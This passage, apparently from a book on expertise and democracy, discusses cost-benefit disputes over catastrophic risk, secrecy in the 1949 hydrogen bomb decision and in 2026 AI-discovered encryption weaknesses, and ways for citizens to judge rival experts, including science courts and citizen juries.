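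This counts against Sunstein's hope that better analysis will calm disputes, but it does not make a false belief true. If tests show that an industrial chemical is harmless, people who still want to ban it must have some other reason, perhaps a dislike of the companies that make it. They ought to defend that reason openly. Kahan and Slovic admitted in a later exchange with Sunstein that they had overstated their position if they seemed to want people to respect every culturally rooted belief, however mistaken.

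They have a stronger case when they doubt that analysts can infer people's values from prices. The wage a roofer demands for dangerous work is poor evidence of what the same person would accept to live with a small risk of a plague started by someone else. When asked in surveys what they would pay to protect a public good, some people refuse to name a price or name an absurd one. Analysts usually discard these answers, which excludes people who think money is the wrong measure from the calculation.

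Kahan's theory also covers fewer risks than it first appears to. Americans do not divide along cultural lines over food colourings or radiation from mobile phones, and on these risks people who know more science agree more with scientists, as Sunstein would expect. A risk can become contested because it is handled badly. By Kahan's account, the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, became a political issue in the United States only after a series of missteps by its manufacturer. Advisers on a new danger may therefore have some time to present the facts before people learn which side their cultural group takes.

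### When the expected loss has no limit

Even analysts who agree about values and can calculate freely may get no usable answer. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed this in a 2009 paper on climate change. An expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. This sum is finite only if the probabilities shrink fast enough as the losses grow.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a disaster costs more than $1 trillion, and that the chance halves each time the loss doubles. The chance of a loss between $1 trillion and $2 trillion is then 0.5 per cent, which adds at least $5 billion to the expected loss. The chance of a loss between $2 trillion and $4 trillion is 0.25 per cent, which adds at least another $5 billion. Every further doubling adds at least as much again, so the expected loss has no limit. If the chance fell to a quarter with each doubling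 instead, each step would add half as much as the one before, and the total would be less than $30 billion. The first pattern has what statisticians call a fat tail, and the second has a thinner one. It would be hard to tell the two apart from a few decades of data on ordinary losses.

In Weitzman's model, people cannot lose more than everything they have, but the harm grows without limit as their consumption falls towards zero. Analysts have to infer the chance of extreme warming from limited evidence, and that uncertainty gives the distribution of outcomes a fat tail. The expected harm is then infinite, and the model implies that it is worth giving up almost anything for a small reduction in the risk. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

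William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about risk and about how much people fear losing everything. He also noted that societies do not treat tiny chances of disaster as infinitely bad. No government spends its whole budget looking for asteroids, and a government that accepted the theorem for asteroids, plagues and climate change could not act on it for all three.

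Both economists knew that analysts can avoid this problem by setting a maximum loss. Shulman and Thornley do so implicitly, since valuing 330 million Americans at $7 million each gives a maximum of about $2,300 trillion. But the choice of maximum can determine the result. In the example above, raising the limit from ten doublings (about $1,000 trillion) to twenty increases the expected loss from at least $50 billion to at least $100 billion. An analyst who counts future generations will want a far higher limit than one who counts only the living, so the result depends on a moral judgement about the event that nobody can observe. Weitzman wanted economists to admit that their precise-looking estimates of the cost of climate change depended on such choices, though he did not think that governments should spend without limit.

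### Evidence or verdict

Most of these objections are much more serious when a rule makes the result of a calculation binding than when the result serves as evidence, and ministers can accept the arithmetic but still choose differently if they give their reasons. Shulman and Thornley propose a binding rule under which governments would fund every measure against global catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test, and they want people who care about the distant future to stop asking for more than that.

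Shulman and Thornley's reason is democratic, since a test based on what citizens are willing to pay seldom makes them pay much more than the protection is worth to them. A policy that counted all possible future people could justify cutting pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would vote out a government that tried it. Because some citizens care about later generations, Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens would pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would support spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster.

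However, adding up willingness to pay gives some citizens more weight than others, unlike an election, in which each has one vote. A citizen who would pay $5,000 for the refuges counts as much as a thousand citizens who would pay $5 each. Agencies avoid this problem when they value deaths, because they use the same figure for rich and poor, but they do not avoid it in general. A policy usually passes a cost-benefit test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do so. Bromley (1990), in *The Ideology of Efficiency*, argued that this standard has no claim to objectivity, although an economist can still be objective in analysing the choices that governments face.

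A minister should give the result of a calculation more weight if it holds up under other people's assumptions. The cheapest pandemic measures look worthwhile on almost any view of what a life is worth, and a minister who rejects them should explain why to the public. In Dahl's example, a small change in values reverses the answer, so an analyst who recommended one strategy would be making the political choice for the minister.

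American law lets calculation settle how to regulate some dangers but not others. Presidents since Ronald Reagan have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, and the Supreme Court has indicated that agencies may not impose costs that significantly exceed the benefits. But in 2001 it held that Congress had forbidden the Environmental Protection Agency to consider costs when setting national limits on air pollution.

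In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when it decides what "adequate protection" of the public requires. Under a rule it adopted in 1988, the agency could order improvements beyond that minimum at existing nuclear plants only if they would make the public substantially safer and justify their cost. Analysts could therefore settle many disputes about extra pumps and valves by comparing costs with benefits, but the commissioners still had to decide, without considering cost, how much protection was adequate.

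## Advice given in secret

Ministers who choose how much risk to accept can defend that choice in public only if they can say what their advisers told them. They often cannot disclose advice about weapons, pathogens and cyberattacks, because the details would help an attacker. Secrecy also removes most of the ways other people could find mistakes in the advice.

When advice is secret, outside scientists cannot check the calculations behind it. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb worked in a closed laboratory, and the bomb exploded with nearly twice the highest yield they had predicted. Experts who would disagree may not know that the government is seeking advice, so a minister can mistake one group's opinion for the view of a whole field. Legislators do not know which questions to ask, and citizens cannot argue about whether the risk is worth taking. A small committee of British ministers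 decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb, and the House of Commons found out 16 months later from a brief answer to a backbencher.

Officials can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) withheld an estimate that a reactor accident might kill 45,000 people, although the estimate would have been of little use to an enemy.

### When secrecy is justified

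Secrecy is easy to justify when a scientist discovers how to make a pathogen spread faster, because publishing the method helps attackers at once, while defenders may need years to develop a vaccine. The case for secrecy is weaker when rivals will probably make the same discovery soon, because secrecy then mainly keeps defenders uninformed. It is weakest for questions such as whether to build a weapon at all, which citizens can usually discuss without knowing how the weapon works.

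Sterre van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), argues that secrecy can be acceptable in a democracy if people can discuss what the government is withholding and the government eventually publishes it. By that standard, officials should say at the outset what kind of information they are withholding, why, and roughly for how long. American practice falls well short, since officials take 57 years on average to declassify nuclear documents, according to a finding van Buuren cites.

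### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by developing the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon then known as the "super". The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) consulted its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The committee's legal role was to advise "on scientific and technical matters", as Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952) noted in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*. But the AEC asked whether it should immediately begin an "all-out" effort to develop the weapon, which was a policy question as well as a technical one.

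Eight members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, after hearing from a State Department official, the AEC's intelligence staff and military chiefs. The committee put its technical account in the main report and the members' views on what to do in two annexes, "attached to the report, but not a part of it" (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

The members wrote that nobody could be sure a design would work without building and exploding it. They gave a concerted effort a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The increase in area is smaller because the area of blast damage grows only with the two-thirds power of the energy. They could not say whether the weapon would destroy more area per dollar than ordinary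 atomic bombs.

All eight opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise:

- Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the weapon. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced.
- The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say so publicly and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. According to the main report, some members would have made American restraint depend on the Soviet response.

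The committee wrote that its reasons came "in large part" from the technical nature of the weapon, but the technical findings alone do not support its conclusion. Its estimate of a better than even chance of success would encourage a government that wanted the bomb. The uncertain cost and the need for tests justified starting with modest research, but not renouncing the weapon permanently. The majority's main reason was that the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage. That was a moral judgement, but it relied on the strategic judgements that ordinary atomic bombs were enough for retaliation and that American restraint might set an example. The same report recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the members were not pacifists.

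Scientists had no special authority on these moral and strategic questions, but the AEC had asked for a recommendation, and secrecy left few others able to raise the moral objection. Officials accepted the members' physics and rejected their ethics, which they could do because the members had kept the annexes separate.

Advisers who favored the bomb also mixed physics with politics. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez lobbied for it. Three of the five AEC commissioners initially opposed the project, but another commissioner, Lewis Strauss, told President Truman that American restraint would not deter the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that a Soviet monopoly of the weapon would be intolerable. Glenn Seaborg, the committee member who missed the meeting, had written to Oppenheimer that he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

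Truman asked three officials to advise him: the secretary of state, the defence secretary and David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman. They met as a group only twice. On 31 January 1950 they recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal voiced objections, and Truman agreed in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. The public knew roughly what was at stake, because a senator had mentioned the project on television in November. But when Truman announced his decision, also on 31 January, he did not say that his scientific advisers had opposed an all-out effort, or why.

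### How the forecasts turned out

The committee's five-year forecast was right. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, three years after the report. The device yielded about 10 megatons, roughly 500 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb, but it was the size of a small building and no aircraft could have carried it. The Castle Bravo test of March 1954, still within the five years, used a design the military could turn into a usable bomb.

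The committee had also been right to doubt Teller's design. In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that it would need far more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, than Teller had assumed, and would probably fail anyway. Ulam and Teller found a different approach in 1951, so Teller was right that a hydrogen bomb could be built but wrong about the design he had been promoting. The committee's forecast came true through an idea that none of its members had in 1949, and one correct forecast at "better than even" odds is little evidence that they were well calibrated.

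The majority were less accurate about the Soviet Union. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would produce a hydrogen bomb within a decade. The Soviet evidence supports Strauss. Soviet scientists tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. They had begun work before Truman's decision, and Andrei Sakharov, one of the bomb's designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

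Other evidence supports the committee. Fermi and Rabi thought the United States would probably detect a Soviet test, and American aircraft did collect debris from the 1953 explosion. In November 1952 the United States tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, about 25 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. Such weapons would have let it retaliate devastatingly without a hydrogen bomb. Neither government proposed a mutual pledge, so nobody can test whether one would have held.

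Scientists corrected Teller's physics despite the secrecy, since Ulam worked at Los Alamos and had access to the secret work. A closed programme can check its own calculations if it employs rivals and listens to them. But the programme had no similar check on the moral question, which physicists with security clearances were no better qualified to answer than ordinary voters.

### Two sets of findings about encryption

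In November and December 2026 the public learned of two sets of findings about encryption, both from unreleased AI models, and many people confused them. Anthropic published the first set, but the companies and the US government withheld the details of the second.

The published results concern lattice cryptography, a leading form of post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers). On 16 November, Anthropic showed them to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes as a new panel of 21 experts. Anthropic released the results and the panel published its review on 30 November.

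The main result was a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind two new American standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that breaking the standards this way would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The reviewers expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep adopting post-quantum encryption. They also wanted standards bodies to prioritise systems based on different mathematics, in case one kind failed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which sets American civilian encryption standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

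The withheld findings concern encryption now in use. On 2 December three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day one of them, the National Security Agency, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses. The companies named no algorithms and said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

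| | Published lattice results | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption affected | New post-quantum standards | Some algorithms now in use |
| People able to check the work | Any cryptographer; CIRG had two weeks' notice | The companies, and the officials and others they chose to brief |
| Public information | The papers and an outside review | The existence of weaknesses, and assurances of no immediate threat |
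| Advice to users | From CIRG and NIST | Mainly from the NSA, its partner agencies and the companies |

The closest thing to a second opinion on the withheld findings came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that he referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. He did not say how the agency had checked the discovery, so readers could not tell how independent its judgement was.

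### Who spoke for the public

Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) that the people who could explain the danger were not talking. NIST's statement appeared to cover only the published results. Academic cryptographers were largely silent. Soghoian understood that those who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke. That left the NSA as the most useful source of technical information.

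The NSA is an awkward representative for the public because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can lose a source of intelligence when everyone's encryption improves. In 2013 NIST advised people to stop using a random number generator that the NSA had helped to develop, after leaked documents raised fears that the agency had deliberately weakened it. None of this shows that the NSA gave bad advice in December 2026, and its advice to upgrade is some evidence of good faith because upgrading would make spying harder. The companies have interests too, since a dangerous discovery advertises what their models can do.

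The vague warnings caused harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes mixed messages that left even security experts struggling to judge the threat, and a plunge in the price of Bitcoin. Soghoian feared that panic would lead organisations to replace their encryption too quickly, which can take important systems offline.

The public could not even tell what the government had asked the companies to do. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Soghoian, citing Reuters, wrote that the NSA had already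 shut the research down and proposed security clearances and a "first look" at findings for any future work. The NSA then disputed the reports of a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but thought it showed smart, proactive thinking. He may be right, but a company that the government treats unfairly under unpublished rules has little basis for a public complaint, and a legislator who thinks the rules are too weak has no text to amend.

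Shafi Goldwasser, a prize-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to any attempt to slow the research, but her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supported caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use. She argued that people come to trust encryption because it survives attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which Fortune disclosed with the article.

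Two companies had just found weaknesses separately, so her argument that a pause would not stop rivals from finding the same ones is strong. Her argument is weaker if the concern is theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the companies' work, and a pause would leave less new research to steal. Whether a pause helps therefore depends on whether rivals are more likely to steal the discovery or make it themselves, and outsiders have no evidence about which is more likely.

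The case for withholding the method is much stronger than the case for a pause, but it weakens with time. If a hostile government has a 20 per cent chance each year of finding the weaknesses itself, the secret has an 89 per cent chance of lasting six months, until about when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have replaced their own encryption. It has only a 41 per cent chance (0.8 to the fourth power) of lasting four years, until about Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems. Even a secret that lasts does not protect old messages, because adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later, as the NSA warned in a passage quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Officials who keep a method secret therefore need to tell people early to upgrade.

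### Which conflicts with democracy are unavoidable

Secrecy about nuclear weapons has lasted much longer than any secrecy proposed for encryption, and its defenders often say that the weapons make it unavoidable. Van Buuren tests this claim by distinguishing conflicts with democracy caused by the weapons themselves from those caused by strategy. She counts a decision as democratic if citizens can control it through elected representatives, through interest groups, or by taking part directly.

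Several familiar restrictions depend on strategy. In every nuclear-armed state for which researchers have information, the executive controls the decision to use the weapons. The usual reason is that a leader may have only minutes to retaliate before incoming missiles destroy the capital. That reason does not apply to a first strike, or to a country that is prepared to retaliate days or weeks later, as India is. In 1985 the United States estimated that after a Soviet attack on Europe it would have two or three days to decide on a nuclear first strike, which is long enough to consult some legislators.

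Deterrence also encourages leaders to bluff. Some voters may want their government to threaten retaliation but never carry it out. A candidate who admitted to sharing this view would weaken the threat, so candidates must sound alike whether or not they would use the weapons, and voters cannot choose between them on this question. Van Buuren thinks a government could avoid this by assuming that the mere existence of its arsenal deters attack. It could then publish much more about costs, accidents and plans, and keep only specific technical details secret. She concedes that people who fear a nuclear attack may find this strategy hard to trust.

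Other conflicts between nuclear weapons and democracy are inherent. In a conventional war, citizens can refuse to enlist or to work in arms factories. A few people can fight a nuclear war, and it may be over before anyone else can object. It could also destroy the courts, the legislature and the voters who would hold leaders responsible. It would affect people all over the world who have no vote in the countries that fight it. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons can never be fully compatible with democracy, though governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic than it is.

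Her point about foreigners sets a very high standard, since a country's carbon emissions also affect people who cannot vote there. Her distinction still helps identify which excuses for secrecy to reject. Some decisions about using nuclear weapons must be made quickly, but decisions about building them do not. Truman had three months between the committee's report and his announcement, and a public debate about whether to build the hydrogen bomb would not have left the country defenceless.

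Robert Dahl's 1953 essay *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* warned that secrecy and technical complexity were leaving atomic policy to a small group largely outside ordinary democratic politics. He developed this concern in a 1985 book on nuclear weapons. Secrecy and complexity make each other worse. A legislator who does not understand bombs can normally ask an independent physicist for help, but not if the physicist is forbidden to see the documents.

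### Partial remedies

Governments can give outside experts security clearances and let them review secret work. Jason, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government in this way since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how the plutonium in warheads ages. It concluded that the plutonium in most warhead types would last at least 100 years, about twice as long as planners had assumed, which weakened the case for replacing it quickly. The government released a summary, so legislators could use the conclusion without seeing the secret data.

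But cleared reviewers depend on the government for access. In 1954 the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance after hearings in which officials used his opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with Jason, which survived because another agency took over the contract. Reviewers would be safer with fixed terms and a right to publish an unclassified statement, including any dissent. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers on the encryption findings and let them talk about them, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government.

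Legislative committees can question officials in private, and unlike reviewers they have a mandate from voters. But access to secrets does not make them sceptical. In 1949 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to full information from the AEC, yet its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, became one of the hydrogen bomb's strongest supporters. Governments may also bypass the legislature. In the 1970s British governments of both main parties spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a programme to improve the country's nuclear missiles, and did not tell Parliament about it until 1980. A committee needs its own technical staff, members who disagree with one another, and control over some of the money.

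Delayed publication works well when defenders need a known amount of time. CIRG had the lattice results for two weeks before they were published, so users got an outside assessment the day they heard the news. Google's security researchers normally give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Replacing encryption takes years, so officials could tie publication to a milestone, such as the move of critical systems to the new standards. They could also require an independent reviewer to approve any extension. Without such a commitment, the delay can become permanent in practice. Most of the 1949 report, for example, stayed classified until 1974, two years after Truman died.

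Partial disclosure can reveal more than officials intend. CIRG has asked AI companies to share what they tried and which encryption systems resisted attack. That would help organisations choose their encryption, but a full list of the systems that resisted would also reveal, by omission, the ones that did not.

The 1949 committee suggested a simpler remedy for decisions about whether to develop a weapon. It recommended declassifying enough to tell the public how destructive the hydrogen bomb would be and that it had no known civilian use, while keeping secret how to ignite it. The AEC instead became stricter about secrecy. In the spring of 1950 it made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue in which the physicist Hans Bethe argued against the bomb. The AEC objected to technical details in the article that Bethe believed were already public.

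## How non-experts can test expert claims

Publishing an expert's reasoning helps only readers who can judge it. Most American voters in 1950 could not have checked Hans Bethe's physics even if the AEC had not censored his article in *Scientific American*. They could still have asked whether Bethe or Edward Teller was more trustworthy, and philosophers have tried to identify what evidence helps answer such questions. Governments can also make rival experts argue in front of citizens who have time to listen.

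### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree, and who has no opinion on the subject worth relying on. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use:

- how the experts argue and answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of them, including their formal qualifications
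- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice listening to two experts debate can rarely tell whether a technical premise is true. But if one expert rebuts every objection and the other never does, Goldman thinks the novice has some reason to believe that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

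Agreement among experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Let H be the hypothesis that a technology is dangerous, and let X and Y mean that two experts each believe it. Goldman's analysis uses the standard rule for updating odds:

odds of H after hearing both = odds before × P(X|H)/P(X|not H) × P(Y|X and H)/P(Y|X and not H)

Suppose a novice starts at even odds that a danger is real, and the first expert would warn of it 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. That expert's warning raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A warning from a second expert who is just as reliable and fully independent raises them to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If the second expert only repeats the first, the second warning adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80 per cent, as it would if a hundred more experts did the same.

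Experts who have read each other's work can still be partly independent if the second would have noticed an error by the first. Many specialists in AI catastrophe have read the same few books and depend on the same few funders, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts. This also applies to experts who say a technology is safe. Soviet reactor engineers who agreed that a catastrophic accident was not credible had trained and worked in the same closed system.

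Qualifications help non-experts most in established fields. A doctorate in nuclear engineering shows that other engineers think its holder has mastered known methods, but there is no comparable body of tested methods for predicting whether people will lose control of an AI system.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Checking for interests is less useful when both sides have something to gain. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what laypeople should do when all the experts may be biased, and suggests that this is the usual situation. One partial answer is to give more weight to experts who speak against their own interests,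 such as a manufacturer's engineer who says its reactor is unsafe. An AI company's warning about its own model is harder to interpret because it also serves as advertising.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Most people cannot judge an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in advance, but on the day anyone can see whether it was right. Novices can seldom check predictions of catastrophe this way. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in 1,000 and another at one in a million. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is 98 per cent on the first estimate and almost 100 per cent on the second, so 20 such years would barely help anyone choose between them. Novices can check the experts' short-range predictions instead, but in the persuasion tournament on existential risk, accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated to participants' long-range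 estimates.

### Anderson's tests

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), she argues that citizens can judge whether trustworthy scientists agree, and that on global warming this is easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web. She proposes three tests of an individual expert:

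- Competence: a scientist who publishes in the field counts for more than one from another field, and a leader whose findings others build on counts for more still.
- Honesty: undisclosed or distorting interests, plagiarism, invented data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents all count against an expert.
- Responsiveness: an expert should answer objections, share data and submit work to peer review before announcing it to the press.

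Her example of unresponsiveness is a sceptic of evolution who claims that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils that connect four-legged land animals to modern whales, and the sceptic repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can still see that the sceptic has not responded to the evidence.

Anderson advises laypeople to accept the view of trustworthy experts once they agree, despite a few dissenters, and to suspend judgement until then. Critics doubt that a secondary education prepares people to find reviews of the scientific literature or to detect invented data. Suspending judgement is a bigger problem for catastrophic risk, because a minister who waits for agreement has chosen to do nothing in the meantime. Secrecy also prevents laypeople from using peer review as a test, as it did with the encryption weaknesses found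 in 2026.

The best test of claims about catastrophic risk is whether experts respond to criticism, because non-experts can apply it without knowing the true probability of a disaster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission passed this test in 1979, when it accepted the Lewis group's criticisms of the Reactor Safety Study and withdrew its support for the study's summary, rather than merely repeating the study's comparison of reactor accidents with meteors.

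People do not always apply such tests fairly. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, Fiorino describes Dorothy Nelkin's research on disputes over a nuclear plant in upstate New York and a new runway at Boston's airport. Nelkin found that people judged experts less by their competence than by which side they supported. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should stop trying to solve Goldman's problem, because novices who try to choose between experts will not reliably end up with better-justified beliefs. This is a good reason for a lone voter to be modest, but it is less persuasive when applied to a group that can spend months questioning both sides.

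### Weinberg's case for hearings

Weinberg supported formal hearings in which people with opposing views argue before a board that then decides. The United States already licensed reactors this way when he wrote in 1972. He thought the hearings produced more factual arguments than ordinary politics, because opponents met face to face, could cross-examine one another and knew the board would ask specific questions.

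Weinberg wanted hearings mainly for trans-scientific questions, which science cannot answer. Hearings are good at revealing whether a witness is candid, but scientific questions depend on the witness's competence, which lawyers are badly placed to judge. When science has no answer, being candid about that matters at least as much as competence. Weinberg divided the dispute over supersonic airliners accordingly. Scientists could settle whether more sunlight causes skin cancer, a hearing might help with the less certain effect of the aircraft's exhaust on the ozone layer, and politicians had to decide whether the aircraft were worth building.

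Harold Green, a law professor, objected that members of the public who oppose a licence usually know less than the company applying for it, and that the AEC's staff took the company's side. Weinberg answered that the staff examined each application so thoroughly that many companies complained. This only partly answers Green, since a staff can be thorough and still share the company's assumptions.

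A dispute soon tested Weinberg's limits on hearings. He considered it a scientific question whether a reactor's emergency cooling system would work, and he feared that public pressure would force a decision before researchers had finished their experiments. The AEC held about 125 days of hearings on the subject in 1972 and 1973. Critics from the Union of Concerned Scientists cross-examined the government's experts. Several of these experts, including researchers from Weinberg's own laboratory at Oak Ridge, voiced doubts that the AEC had played down.

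The AEC then tightened its rules, lowering the maximum temperature that the metal around the fuel could reach in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The hearings revealed a disagreement among the government's own experts, but settling the physics took years of further experiments. Cross-examination can therefore be useful even on questions that science can answer, as long as the experiments continue.

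### The science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted to use similar methods to establish facts. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), he first proposed an "institution for scientific judgment" in 1967 because he distrusted advisory committees, whose members often had preconceived ideas and did not answer to the public. He wanted to separate scientific questions from moral and political ones, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of distinguished judges to the proposal.

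In 1976, President Ford's administration set up a task force chaired by Kantrowitz. It proposed that scientists argue each side of a dispute before a panel of judges from neighbouring scientific fields. The judges would list the undisputed claims, rule on disputed ones where they could, and say where the evidence was too weak to do so. They would not recommend a policy. Twenty-eight leading scientific organisations endorsed testing the procedure.

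Critics made three main objections. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which questions to put to the court was already a political act. The legal scholar Abraham Sofaer argued that adversary procedures aim at fairness and are "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth. Others feared that a ruling would carry so much authority that it would discourage further research.

Supporters hoped to test the court in a dispute over a high-voltage power line across Minnesota farmland. The farmers refused because they saw it as a ploy to give power to unelected experts, according to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024). Political support had faded by 1978, and as Jurs notes, the court never had a full-scale trial. The farmers' refusal supports Casper's objection, because they were disputing who should bear the burden of the line as well as its effects,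 and a court confined to facts could have addressed only part of their complaint.

### Pamuk's citizen jury

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk has revived Kantrowitz's idea of a science court. Her version, described in *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"* (2022), a short article about her book, keeps his opposing advocates but replaces the scientist judges with a jury of citizens, who consider facts and values together. She told Undark in *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) that the organisers would select jurors at random. The jurors would hear scientists question one another about a choice, such as strict or looser Covid-19 lockdowns, and then recommend one of the two policies. The government would not have to follow their advice.

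Pamuk's design avoids Casper's objection by admitting values openly, but it makes false balance more likely. If 95 specialists in 100 hold one view, a court with one advocate on each side gives the other five half the speaking time, and a jury may conclude that the field is evenly split. Organisers can reduce this danger by telling jurors how many specialists hold each view and how independent those specialists are, and by reserving the court for disputes in which experts are truly divided. But whoever decides which disputes qualify has some of the power Pamuk wants to give to citizens.

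Courts also reward persuasive advocates, who may not be the most accurate scientists. Cross-examination helps because it lets the other side expose a weak argument that sounds good. It works less well if one side has far more money to prepare. Public funding for both sides, written evidence exchanged in advance and technical staff who work for the jury would reduce the advantage of having a good speaker.

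A choice between two policies might also leave out the best one. For example, it might be best to allow a dangerous experiment in a safer laboratory or with a weakened organism, but neither advocate might suggest that.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science* adds that many jurors would arrive with preconceptions and that legislators could ignore the verdict. Random selection should at least give the jury roughly the same mix of preconceptions as the public. Letting legislators ignore the verdict is reasonable if they have to explain why, because it keeps the decision with people voters can remove.

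Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, doubts that laypeople can judge particular experiments. In Undark's *Risky Science and Public Consent*, she told Pamuk that people had asked her whether a bite from a genetically engineered mosquito would turn them into a mosquito. Charo would let the public say how much it values a benefit and how much risk it will tolerate, then leave the assessment to technical experts appointed by elected governments. Pamuk replied that imposing a technology on frightened people would make them trust scientists even less, and that the remedy is to help them understand it. The people in Charo's story had attended one talk. Jurors who spent weeks on the subject would probably lose that fear, though they might still be unable to judge an ecologist's model of what the mosquitoes would do in the wild.

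### The Cambridge review of 1976

Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already given such a decision to a group of residents. In the early 1970s scientists developed recombinant DNA, a technique for joining DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Some feared it might accidentally create a new disease. Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments at "P3", the second-highest level of containment, which requires restricted access and airflow that keeps microbes from drifting out. Harvard's biologists disagreed about the plan. George Wald, a Nobel laureate, and Ruth Hubbard opposed it, while the molecular biologist Mark Ptashne defended it.

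The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, brought the dispute before the city council in June 1976. He favoured a ban of at least two years. In July the council instead asked for a three-month moratorium on P3 and higher-risk work, which it later extended. The city also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the matter.

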